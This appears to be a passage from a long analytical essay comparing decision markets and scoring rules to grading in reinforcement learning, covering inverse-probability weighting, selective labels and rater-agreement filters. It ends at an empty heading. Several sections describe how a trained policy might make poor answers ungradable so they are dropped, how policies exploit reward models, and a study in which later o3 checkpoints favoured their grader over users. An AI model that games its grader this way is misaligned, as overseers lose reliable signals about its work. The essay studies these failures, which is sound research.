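| No random choice | 0 | 0.222 |
| 1% random choice, ordinary scores | 0.002 | 0.217 |
| 1% random choice, scores divided by the chance | 0.222 | −0.098 |

With ordinary scores, the honest expert earns her 2/9 only the 1% of the time that the company tries solar, while the liar earns it 99% of the time. The liar would lose 0.32 for her false forecast if the company tried wind, but that almost never happens. She does even better with a milder lie, since putting wind just below solar's 1/3 gives her an expected score of 0.220. In this example, randomness with ordinary scores would make honesty the better strategy only if the company took the option with the worse forecast almost half the time, and then it would hardly be using the forecasts.

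Dividing each score by the chance that the company would try that option corrects the rewards for both honesty and lying. If the chance was 1%, the score counts a hundredfold. The honest expert now gets full credit for correcting the solar forecast, even though the company rarely tests it, and the liar loses the full 0.32 for what she said about wind. Even the milder lie earns 0.213, slightly less than honesty.

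The weights have to use the right chances, though. Chen and Kash found that their proportional rule, which works for a single expert, fails in a market, and concluded that "simply adding randomness is not a panacea". Suppose the market gives the two options 80% and 70%, and a trader arrives who agrees. She should leave the forecasts alone, but she does best by changing both to 75%. This lowers her own forecast's expected score by 0.005. It also makes the company less likely to pick the better option, which lowers the old forecast's expected score by 0.01. Because the market subtracts the old forecast's score from hers, she gains 0.005 overall. The price then stays at 75% for both options, and the company learns nothing about which is better.

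Chen and Kash's scoring rule fails because it depends only on the forecast it is scoring. It weights the old forecast by the chances that forecast would have produced, but the company chooses using the chances from the new forecast, so the two no longer cancel. Chen and Kash left open whether any random rule would work in a market. The 2011 paper on decision markets solved this problem the same year by making the payment depend on the chances the decision maker actually uses.

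### What the weights cost

Rewarding honesty this way makes payments vary widely. In the example with a 1% random choice, the honest expert gets nothing 99 times in 100. The other time, she receives 66.7 if solar makes a loss and pays 66.7 if it makes a profit. Her average payment is 0.222, with a standard deviation about thirty times as large. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, give this variance and the decision maker's large possible losses as reasons to look for designs that need no random choice.

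The possible losses grow without limit as an option's chance of being tried approaches zero. Chen and colleagues show in the 2011 paper how to fit the chances to a budget. Each option's minimum chance is the largest unweighted payment that the final forecast could require for it, divided by the budget. For solar the largest payment is 2/3, so a company with a budget of 10 has to try solar at least 6.7% of the time, and one with a budget of 100 at least 0.67%. The decision maker can give the remaining probability to the favourite. If the minimum chances add up to more than one, no rule fits the budget.

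The manager in the hiring example must also be prepared to hire the developer whom everyone expects to be slower. The researchers think it is not credible that managers would do this, and experts have no reason to be accurate about an option they don't believe could be tried. The manager doesn't need to announce each option's chance of being chosen in advance. She can set the chances after seeing the final forecast, as long as every option has some chance and the experts trust her to weight the payments accordingly.

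Hanson notes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions also avoid a separate bias in these markets, which arises when new information comes out after traders set a price but before the decision.

### The overworked teaching assistant

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant with time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to grade some questions than others, students will study for those and neglect the rest. To prevent this, the assistant has to give every question some chance of being graded and divide each mark by the chance that its question was graded.

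Suppose the exam has an algebra question, which the assistant grades 80% of the time, and a proof, which he grades 20% of the time. A student would earn 6 marks for the algebra and 9 for the proof. With the weights, she gets 6/0.8 = 7.5 when he grades the algebra and 9/0.2 = 45 when he grades the proof. Her average total is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 45 = 15, the same as if he had graded both. An extra mark on either question raises that average by one. Without the weights, an extra mark on the algebra would raise her average four times as much as one on the proof.

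An overseer who grades only some of a policy's outputs is in a similar position. The exam is a closer comparison than the market in one respect, because a student, like a policy, produces the work being graded, while an expert only comments on options that others will carry out.

Two features carry over well. One is that there is no incentive without a test. This limit is inherent in reinforcement learning, because the policy is rewarded only for what it did. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that routes messages. Sending a message to one unit shows whether that unit was the right one, but not which other unit would have been. If the overseer then discards the case, training loses even the information about the unit that was chosen.

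The other feature is influence over what gets tested. The energy expert got wind ruled out by giving it a bad forecast, and a policy may be able to get an answer dropped by writing it so that nobody can grade it. This is output-determined voiding. Input-determined voiding is more like a teaching assistant announcing before the exam that there will be no proofs, so nothing a student writes can change which questions count.

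### The half of the correction that training already has

The standard update in reinforcement learning already contains a form of inverse-probability weighting. Let π(a) be the chance that the policy writes answer a. The policy learns about a only when it writes it, so common answers get far more feedback than rare ones. However, the update acts on the logarithm of π(a), and the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Averaged over many attempts, the contribution of answer a is

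π(a) × reward × (slope of π(a)) / π(a) = reward × (slope of π(a))

and π(a) cancels just as R(P, a) did.

In a training scheme described in *Narrow Decision Models*, the model gives each option a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the option it picked had probability p, the reward is 1 − p when the option is right and −p when it is wrong. On average, the updates push the model in the same direction as applying the quadratic scoring rule directly to all the probabilities. So the model learns to give honest probabilities, although it gets feedback only on the option it picked. The paper predicts that a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would make the model overconfident.

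This correction accounts for the chance that the policy writes an answer, but not for the chance that the overseer can grade it. If the overseer grades every tidy proof but only one in four untidy ones, and drops the rest, an untidy proof gets on average about a quarter of the feedback it otherwise would. To undo this, someone would have to multiply the feedback on the graded untidy proofs by four.

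### Where the comparison is looser

The theorems are about forecasts, but most of what a policy does isn't forecasting. An expert in a decision market has a belief, and honesty means reporting it. When a policy writes a proof, there may be no belief to report, and the closest thing to honesty is that the best proof has the highest expected reward. The theorems don't show whether a policy would find it easier to get a good reward by improving its proofs or by making the bad ones impossible to grade. They also don't show whether a policy would find an ungraded answer attractive. In the energy example, the expert wanted the wind bets voided because she had nothing to gain from them and her lie would have cost her money.

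Impossibility theorems also describe the worst case. They show that under some beliefs and prices, lying pays more than honesty or just as much, but not how often those beliefs and prices occur. An expert who expects to earn the same either way might well tell the truth out of habit.

The theorems also assume an expert who knows the rules, works out the expected payment for every possible report and picks the one with the highest. Gradient training instead tries out variations and reinforces those that score well, so it might not find the same manipulations.

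Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested this in a simulation. A decision maker had to pick one of two urns, preferring one with two-thirds red balls to one with one-third. Several simple learning programs received private clues about the urns and took turns adjusting the forecasts. They started with no strategy and learned only by following the gradient of their scores. The programs quickly learned to report accurately when the decision maker chose at random and divided each score by the probability of picking that urn, but they learned to manipulate the forecasts when the decision maker always took the urn with the better forecast, much as the theory predicts.

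So manipulation doesn't require a trader who understands the rules. But the decisions in the manipulated markets were often surprisingly good, which suggests that broken incentives do less damage on average than the worst case implies. The programs also had only a small table of adjustable numbers each, and they produced nothing but forecasts. A language model has far more ways to influence its grader, but most would be much harder to find by trial and error.

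Trial and error matters because training can only reinforce what the policy already does occasionally. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models this with a small artificial policy trained by the group-average method. Each possible action has a quality, which determines its reward, and may show a trait that doesn't affect the reward. If no action shows the trait, it can't become more or less common. A trader could think of a new lie and use it at once, but a policy has to produce an ungradable answer by chance before training can make such answers more likely.

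The same experiment shows that training can change a trait even when the reward never depends on it, so "no test, no incentive" is too simple a description. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in high-quality actions and rarer when it tended to occur in low-quality ones. If a policy's untidy proofs share habits with its tidy ones, grading the tidy ones will change both. Careful reasoning learned on problems with checkable answers may carry over to the rest, but so may a habit of trying to impress the grader.

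Large models may come to resemble the calculating trader more as training goes on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a single training run that included no safety training. Each version was taught that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then tested to see which it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader. A model like this wouldn't need to discover an ungradable style by accident if it could work out from what it knows about the grader that the style would be rewarded. But this is an extrapolation, because the experiment was about what graders reward, not what they fail to grade.

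Perhaps the most important difference is that the energy company sets the chances itself, so it can divide by them exactly. An overseer who drops a proof because he can't follow it isn't choosing at random, and nobody knows what chance that proof had of being graded. That chance could be estimated for proofs that some reviewers can follow and others can't. For a proof that no available reviewer could follow, the chance is zero, and no weight can make up for the missing grade. The overseer would first have to give such proofs a real chance of being judged, for instance by sending a random sample of them to someone better able to judge them.

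## Ways round the impossibility and the dispute over conditional markets

There are ways to get honest advice from experts who could otherwise gain by lying, without ever taking a bad option at random, but each has a drawback. A separate dispute, mostly in blog posts, is about whether a bet that may be cancelled measures the right thing even when every trader is honest. This dispute matters more for training, because an overseer's grades can mislead in the same way without anyone gaming them.

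### Asking only for a recommendation

Chen and colleagues end their 2014 article with a simple design. The company asks one expert which energy source to choose, follows her advice and gives her a share of the profit. Suppose success would bring in $1 million, failure would bring in nothing, and her share is 1%. If she thinks wind has a 2/5 chance of success and solar 1/3, recommending wind is worth $4,000 to her on average and recommending solar about $3,300. She therefore recommends wind, and the company never has to try solar. She can't gain by steering it towards a worse investment, because her pay depends on the profit, not on the accuracy of a forecast.

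A suitable payment exists for any decision maker who maximises expected value. None exists for someone who would rather toss a coin between two options than choose either one, because an expert paid by a scoring rule can't expect to earn more from the coin toss than from the better option. The design is also limited to one expert, so it can't pool what many people know, as a market can.

The company might want to know more than which option to take. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out how much more information it can pay her for. Scoring her forecast for the option she recommends would again draw her towards predictable options. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns her 0.25 on average if she recommends the best option and it has four equally likely outcomes, but 1 if she recommends a bad option that is certain to lead to one poor outcome.

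They prove that no other rule fully avoids this. A payment that gives the expert no reason to recommend a worse option can give her a strict reason to be honest about only one feature of an option's results, their expected utility, which is their average value to the decision maker. The company can't also pay her to reveal the spread of possible results or the chance of a particular one.

The simplest rule that elicits both the recommendation and its value, when values are positive, is

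payment = μ × y − μ²/2

where μ is the value she predicts and y is the value that results. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, this is half of the payment that stopped a single expert from steering the decision towards the more predictable option. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such rules as selling shares in the project at rising prices. The expert buys until the next share costs more than she thinks it is worth, which reveals her estimate, and once she owns shares she wants the project to succeed.

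With several experts, the mechanism must not let anyone short-sell the shares and so profit when the project does badly. The expert in the energy market held such a position after she lowered the solar forecast, so she wanted the company to make an investment she expected to fail.

An overseer could copy this design by letting a model choose which of several drafts to submit and state the grade it expects. The overseer wouldn't have to grade the other drafts, but someone would still have to judge the submitted one and give it a numerical grade. If that draft is a proof nobody can follow, the shares pay nothing. So the design reduces how much work has to be checked, but it doesn't help when the work is too hard to check.

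### Setting predictors against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes a scheme that doesn't require putting a value on every outcome, which is often difficult. Two or more predictors forecast the results of every option. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. The decision maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast and chooses the option that looks best.

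In Othman and Sandholm's logarithmic example, a lone expert gains by talking down the option with a 50% chance of success in favour of the one with 25%. Suppose she now has an honest rival. If she says 20% for the better option, the decision maker goes by the rival's 50% and takes that option anyway, and she scores about 0.10 less than the rival on average. If she talks up the worse option to 60%, the decision maker takes it, but she scores about 0.11 less on average than the rival, who said 25%. Steering the decision maker towards a more predictable option no longer gives her an advantage, because it raises the rival's score as much as her own.

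Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes her preferred option and all the predictors are honest about it. They have no reason to lie about the rejected options, but they have only a weak reason to be accurate about them. Hudson also proves that any rule with these properties must be zero-sum if it treats all outcomes alike, and concludes that an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

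The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, honest forecasts can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the rival gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit, as the energy market did, and the expert honestly says 1/3. The decision maker goes by the more favourable figure and invests in solar, so the expert earns her 2/9 and the company gets the worse investment. Hudson also considers averaging the forecasts, but that wouldn't help here because solar's average of 1/2 still beats wind's 2/5. Hudson calls differing information the main open theoretical question, but considers it less of a concern when both predictors are part of the same model.

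One suggestion in the online discussion of the scheme is to split the work between two experts. The first recommends an option in return for a share of the result, and the second, who has no say in the choice, forecasts that result. Both then have reason to be honest even if they disagree. But the decision maker must again put a value on outcomes, and neither arrangement pools what the experts know.

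Hudson tested the zero-sum scheme on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. The training deliberately let each network learn from the way its forecasts changed the decision. Under an ordinary accuracy score, forecasts for the chosen action improved the most, but accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. The worse a network's forecast for an action, the more the training pushed it to prevent that action from being chosen. Training never corrected forecasts for actions that were never chosen, so the problem reinforced itself. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned.

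Hudson considers a use close to grading, in which a model proposes many actions, only one can be tried, and the predictors' forecasts serve as grades for the rest. This requires accurate forecasts for the untried actions too. One of the theorems shows that the decision maker can get them by choosing at random among the actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth, so she never has to risk a disastrous one. This is less demanding than full support. An overseer copying the scheme would need two predictors with much the same information and a reliable verdict on whatever was tried, because neither predictor gets a score without one.

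### Scoring against another signal

A forecast can be scored against another signal instead of the outcome, as in Wang and Pfeiffer's 2023 paper on proxy forecasting, which takes the idea from research on peer prediction. Suppose an engineer will write one report on solar and another on wind before the company invests. The company could pay experts to predict how favourable each report will be. Both reports arrive whatever the company decides, so it cancels no bets and can simply take the better option.

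The drawback is that the experts now have a reason to predict the engineer's report instead of the profits. If they know that the engineer is too fond of solar, they do best by forecasting a glowing report. An overseer would therefore need a second signal that exists for every answer, reflects its quality and is outside the model's control. For example, a second reader can give an opinion of a proof whether or not anyone can establish that the proof is right. But if the proof is written in a way that impresses all readers, the signal rewards the impressive writing.

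### What a cancelled bet measures

Hanson calls government by decision markets futarchy. Voters choose the goals, and the government adopts whichever policies the markets rate best for reaching them. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* that this doesn't work, even if the prices are perfect.

Dynomight's opening example is a bet on Tesla's share price that counts only if the board fires Elon Musk. Firing him might help the company slightly. But it may also be a sign that the head of the board has turned against him and will harm Tesla to hurt him. A sensible trader would therefore pay less for the bet, even though she thinks the firing itself would help. The board wants to know what effect firing Musk would have, but the price also reflects whatever else is likely to be true if he is fired.

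Anders_H (2015) made the argument earlier, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, by imagining seven equally likely states of the world before an election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. North Korea attacks in two of them, whoever wins, so the true risk is 2/7 under either president. But Clinton wins in three of the states, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The market therefore puts the risk at 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, and voters who trust it will choose Bush for no good reason. The two estimates differ because the leader whose survival makes an attack possible happens to survive more often in the states where Clinton wins.

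Anders_H thought that, in theory, it would work for the voters to commit to choosing the president by the market's final prices alone. Dynomight disagrees, and the best example uses two coins. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. After trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

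Coin A is slightly better, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect to learn before the market closes whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. Suppose a trader buys coin B at 60 cents. If it always lands heads, which has a 59% chance, the price rises, the organiser flips it and she gains 40 cents. If it always lands tails, the price collapses and she gets her money back. Her average gain is 0.59 × 40 = 23.6 cents, and she would make a profit on average at any price below a dollar.

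### The test on Manifold

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up this market and arranged for the truth about coin B to come out 24 hours before the close. According to the site's newsletter, in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed coin B to about 90%. Another user opened side markets meant to correct the price, but they made no difference.

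So Dynomight was right about the prices during trading. The decision itself was safe, however, because by the close everybody knew which kind of coin B was. Dynomight admitted this and described a second version where the decision can go wrong too. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market immediately and a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, so each is equally likely to come first. If traders ignore small mistakes by others, someone who pays x for coin B expects to gain

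½ × (0.59 − x) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − x)

which is zero when x is about 0.74. Coin B trades at 74 cents and coin A at 60, and half the time the market ends at those prices and picks the worse coin. That costs only one percentage point, but the same arithmetic allows bigger mistakes. A trick coin with just a 45% chance of being the always-heads kind would trade at 62 cents and still beat coin A.

Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't solve the problem. The proof covers any payout rule based on the price paid, the final price and the outcome, with a refund whenever the final price is below some threshold. Two traders may agree about how likely the bet is to go ahead and about everything that happens if it does, but disagree about how the cancelled cases would have turned out. They expect the same return from any purchase, so they will pay the same price even though their overall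 forecasts differ. The proof resembles the one about Ann and Bob, and random choice avoids the problem in the same way. Dynomight accepts that such fixes exist but says they all have drawbacks. In the meantime, conditional prices are worth having if people treat them as sceptically as any other correlation.

The newsletter accepts the coin example and disputes only the word "fundamental". It compares the problem to gerrymandering, which lets a minority win an election but doesn't prove that republics can't work. It also reports a second experiment, in which Manifold's traders used a decision market to choose rock-paper-scissors moves and beat a single opponent 4–3. This is very weak evidence, as the newsletter partly admits, because random moves would win such a match half the time.

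### Hanson's replies and the 2026 exchange

Hanson had been calling the problem "decision selection bias" since a talk in 1999, and his slides for *Conditional Markets* list it among the potential problems. In his reply to Dynomight, Hanson agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to new information arriving between the price and the decision. If nothing new can arrive in between, the decision can't reveal anything the price has left out.

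His advice is therefore to let people with inside information trade, and to announce the decision just before making it. When the timing is uncertain, as in the second coin game, he would run a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option alongside the two coins. This seems to solve the problem in the coin examples, but it works only if the decision maker knows nothing that the traders don't.

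Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which market prices wrongly favour keeping a company's chief executive. He built it as a worst case and argues that such reversals are rare. As a safeguard, he suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that would otherwise be accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but concedes that estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

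A reader of the post asked whether the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random, and it seems they would. If the market accepts half of all proposals and 5% of those are then rejected at random, 2.5 in every 100 proposals are rejected at random and 50 because the market disliked them. Only about one rejection in 21 is random, so a price that covers all rejections still mostly reflects proposals the market disliked.

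In January 2026 another post, *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argued that the bias needs no outside information. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. Good and bad times are equally likely, national welfare is 1.0 in good times and 0.5 in bad, and the statue would lower it by 0.05 either way. (The figures are illustrative, but the formula comes from the post.) If traders believe that the market approves such statues 80% of the time in good times and 20% in bad, approval becomes a sign of good times. Average welfare is then 0.85 given approval and 0.60 given rejection, so the market approves the statue even though it would lower welfare in good times and bad.

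The weak point is the 80% figure, which the post's model assumes rather than derives from a market that decides by price. If the market approved the statue every time, approval would carry no information about the economy. But the bets on rejection would never settle, so nobody would lose money by holding absurd beliefs about rejection. The post calls these beliefs superstitions, and they are hard to dislodge for the same reason that experts are careless about untested options.

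The post also gives reasons to doubt that randomness solves the problem. Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip shrinks the gap in the bronze bull example only from 0.25 to about 0.235. Settling bets only in the random cases would give a true estimate of the statue's effect but would make manipulation cheap. With 1% random cases, a contractor who bids up its own proposal loses its stake only 0.5% of the time, while the inflated price influences nearly every decision. Weighting the bets as Chen and colleagues do would in theory restore the full cost of manipulation, but traders would have to guarantee very large sums.

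The post's only real-world evidence comes from Ford, which ran internal markets in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like a new feature if Ford tested it. Prices for the weaker features were much too high. Perhaps traders assumed that a feature good enough to test must have some merit. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those bets, which would also explain why traders didn't bother to bid the prices down.

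### A score that counts only if the case resolves

Both sides accept that the price of a bet that may be cancelled reflects only the cases in which the bet goes ahead. They disagree about how often this leads to bad decisions and how easily those can be prevented. An average grade that leaves out unresolved answers likewise reflects only the answers that were resolved.

Suppose an overseer compares two methods of writing proofs, with 100 proofs from each. The first method gets 60 right, and the overseer can grade all 100. The second gets 45 right, and he can follow all of those, but he can refute only five of its 55 wrong proofs and can't make sense of the other 50. If he drops those 50, the second method scores 45 out of 50, or 90%, against 60% for the first. Like coin B, the second method looks better because most of its failures are dropped, even though nobody lied or tried to confuse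 him.

Omitting a proof would be harmless if the reason had nothing to do with its quality, such as a server crash the proof didn't cause. Otherwise, Hanson's main remedy doesn't work here. It requires the decision to follow the price so closely that no information arrives in between, but an overseer can learn whether a proof can be graded only by trying to grade it. The overseer therefore always learns this after the proof is written and before its score counts, which is the same order of events that biases the price of coin B.

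## What a reward model learns when only judged cases have labels

A reward model trained only on the proofs an overseer could follow can go wrong in the same way as the overseer's comparison of the two methods. Researchers who build prediction tools for courts, banks and hospitals call this the selective labels problem. It arises whenever an earlier decision about a case determines whether anyone learns its outcome.

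### Bail decisions

The standard example comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. A judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, and only a released defendant can fail to appear for trial. The records therefore contain outcomes only for the defendants judges released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge, who also sees them in person, releases 60, and 6 of these fail to return to court. Another 20 of the 40 she detains would have failed to return. A model trained only on the released defendants will estimate the risk for this record at 10%, although the risk for the whole group is 26%. A court that relied on the model and released everyone with this record would see more than twice as many failures as it expected.

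Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded features and D the judge's decision, with D = 1 for release. The court wants P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given the record. Training on the observed outcomes instead estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance given the record and the judge's decision to release, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). A bigger sample doesn't help, because a million defendants selected in the same way would also suggest a risk of 10%. The same problem affects testing, as Chen, Li and Mao point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2025). However much data there is, a model's error rate on labelled cases measures only how well it does on the sort of case that gets a label.

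The problem also affects AI systems that assist with such decisions. According to D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve.

### When missing labels do no harm

The two probabilities are equal if two conditions hold. First, which cases get judged depends only on recorded features and chance. If the judge had picked her 60 defendants at random, about 26% of them would have failed to return, and the model would have learned the right figure. Second, every kind of case sometimes gets a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release them, there are no outcomes for them, and a model's predictions about them are based on other defendants.

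Even when both conditions hold, the mix of cases may be unrepresentative. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) gives the example of online shoppers, who mostly compare the products a site shows them, so a simple tally of their choices partly reflects what they were shown rather than what they like. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the mix, as it does for forecasts about rarely chosen options.

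*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) states the same two conditions for human votes on language models' answers. Every pair of answers must have some chance of getting a vote, and among pairs with the same recorded features, whether a vote is missing must not depend on what the vote would have been. If either condition fails, no method can guarantee an unbiased result without further assumptions or information.

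A reward model has an advantage over the bail model because it receives the same answer the rater reads, whereas a judge notices things in court that never reach the file. Whether a rater gives up on a proof probably depends mostly on the text, and otherwise on the rater's knowledge and patience, which have little to do with whether the proof is right. The requirement that every kind of case sometimes gets a label is harder to meet, because some proofs may be too hard for any rater to judge.

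Differences between judges can help a little. Suppose the court assigns defendants to judges at random, and a more lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants with this record, of whom 14 fail to return. She releases 20 more defendants than the stricter judge, and 8 more fail to return, a rate of 40%. Chen and colleagues give conditions under which a ratio like this correctly estimates the failure rate for all defendants with this record. The main one is that the judges' difference in leniency is unrelated to risks that only they can see. That condition fails here because the lenient judge's extra releases are riskier than average, so the estimate of 40% is well above the true 26%.

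Chen and colleagues consider this condition too strong and also derive bounds that don't require it. In the example, the 20 people whom even the lenient judge detains might all have returned, or none of them might have, so the risk for the whole group is between 14% and 34%. A developer could derive similar bounds by assigning proofs at random to raters of different ability. But if half of the proofs are too hard for any rater to follow, the bounds will be at least 50 percentage points apart.

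### Scores that nobody has checked

A reward model extrapolates when it scores answers that raters skipped. Suppose raters can judge proofs of up to two pages and mark anything longer "can't tell". Among the short proofs, the longer ones tend to be more complete, so the reward model learns to add a point per page. If it continues the pattern, a ten-page proof scores eight points more than a two-page one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that a person would prefer the longer proof 99.97% of the time, although no rater has judged a proof that long.

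Extrapolation can also be right, or too pessimistic. But training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, so it tends to favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose ten styles of proof are equally good but none has been judged, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring style will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and training will push the policy towards it. Training is much less likely to expose an underestimate, because it moves the policy away from low-scoring answers.

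*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) attributes this kind of exploitation, which researchers call reward hacking, to a mismatch between a fixed set of human judgments and a policy whose answers keep changing. New human judgments of the current policy's answers can correct many of the reward model's errors, but not its errors about ten-page proofs if raters keep marking those "can't tell".

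### What a unanimity filter does to the scores

Developers also remove judged cases when the judges disagree. HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has several ratings for each answer, and its original release left out answers on which raters disagreed strongly. Removing such cases makes the remaining preferences look stronger than they are.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Three raters vote on each pair of this kind, and the developer keeps the pair only if all three agree. They all choose A with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and all choose B with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. The developer therefore keeps 28% of the pairs, and A wins 0.216/0.280 = 77% of those.

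This filter violates the condition that which option a vote favors must not affect whether the vote goes missing. A vote for A is kept if the other two raters also choose A, which happens 36% of the time, whereas a vote for B is kept only 16% of the time.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. For any share p of raters who prefer A, the odds after filtering are p³/(1 − p)³, and

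log(p³/(1 − p)³) = 3 × log(p/(1 − p))

The gap between A and B therefore triples, from 0.41 to 1.22. With n raters per pair, it would grow n times.

If raters are interchangeable, so that every vote is a noisy reading of the same underlying scores, the filter only triples every gap between rewards, and the ranking of answers stays the same. A training method that divides rewards by their spread cancels the factor of three. In methods that weigh the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, tripling the rewards is like cutting the penalty to a third, which the developer can correct by raising the penalty.

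The result is different when raters fall into groups with different preferences. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and all of them always vote according to their ranking. Panels of three raters, drawn at random from the whole pool, judge each pair of answers equally often. The table gives the scores that best fit the votes, with C's score set to zero because only the differences between scores matter.

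| Votes used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Unanimous panels only | 3.21 | 2.88 | 0 |

With every vote included, B scores highest because everyone ranks it first or second. After filtering, A scores highest, although 40% of raters put it last. No set of scores fits raters who disagree in this way, so the fitted scores are a compromise between the three pairs. The filter changes that compromise by raising A's win rate over both B and C from 60% to 77%. If it had only tripled the original scores, B would have stayed ahead.

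Camps cause another kind of distortion if each panel comes from a single camp, as it might when raters share an office or a language. Suppose three-quarters of the panels come from a camp whose members each have a 70% chance of choosing A, and the rest come from a camp that always chooses B. A gets 52.5% of all votes. Because the smaller camp's members always agree, the filter keeps all of their panels but only 37% of the larger camp's. A's share of the remaining votes drops to 49%, and B becomes the favourite.

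### Evidence from raters who disagree

These results are derivations that assume the reward model fits the votes as well as it can. No experiment covered here tests the unanimity filter itself, but two studies tested a milder method, majority voting. With three raters, replacing the individual votes with the majority's choice turns a 60% preference into 65%.

The studies also suggest that camps among raters are a realistic worry. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined HelpSteer2, with its high-disagreement samples restored, and MultiPref, which has four raters per pair. Raters diverged on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. By the researchers' analysis, more than 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague request. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the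 raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Errors in the answers played a part in only 24% of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 14% of those in MultiPref.

Raters' tastes may not fall into distinct groups, however, and a developer may be unable to find out whether they do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that a developer can't identify the mix of rater types from choices between two answers, no matter how many choices are collected. Raters would have to rank three or more answers at a time.

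Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every individual vote. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the majority-vote model gave the reply it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning, against 67% for the other model. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. The gaps between the two replies' scores were roughly twice as large in the majority-vote model. On HelpSteer2 pairs where raters agreed, the models differed less, at 75% against 72%. Majority voting therefore exaggerated preferences, but by an amount that varied with the data. Training on every vote only partly fixed the problem, because both models still favoured one reply about as strongly on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs that didn't.

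In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison and then trained policies. One reward model learned the share of raters who preferred each reply, while another learned only the majority's choice. The majority-vote model again had larger gaps. When it was trained on MultiPref, its predictions on a benchmark of real human preferences had an average squared error of 0.295, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The model that learned the shares had an error of 0.236. On RewardBench, however, the majority-vote model was more accurate, at 75.9% against 71.7%.

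The two reward models did about equally well at picking the best of several finished answers. But when Fang and colleagues used them for reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the majority-vote model quickly got worse, as measured by a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. Exaggerated scores would have roughly this effect, since picking the best answer depends only on the ranking, while the size of a training update can also depend on the gaps between scores. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a third reward model, which learned from the shares but also estimated how uncertain each score was, led to the same decline.

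Keeping only cases where raters agree also doesn't remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of raters whose condition at the time pushes their judgments in one direction, moving a preference from 50% to 53%. A reward model would learn this as a slight but real preference. Keeping only cases where all three raters on a panel agree would increase the preference to 59%.

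Liu and colleagues view agreement filters more favourably, and say that theirs reduced systematic bias because people endorsed most of the labels it kept. But they checked only which reply people thought was better, and labels can be right about that while greatly overstating how much better people thought it was. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats removing inconsistent items as the simplest option, but warns that it may discard valid signal along with the noise. Its alternatives are to give such items less weight or to have the reward model treat them as more uncertain. These seem safer when the disagreement is a matter of taste.

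### A model that chooses its own labels

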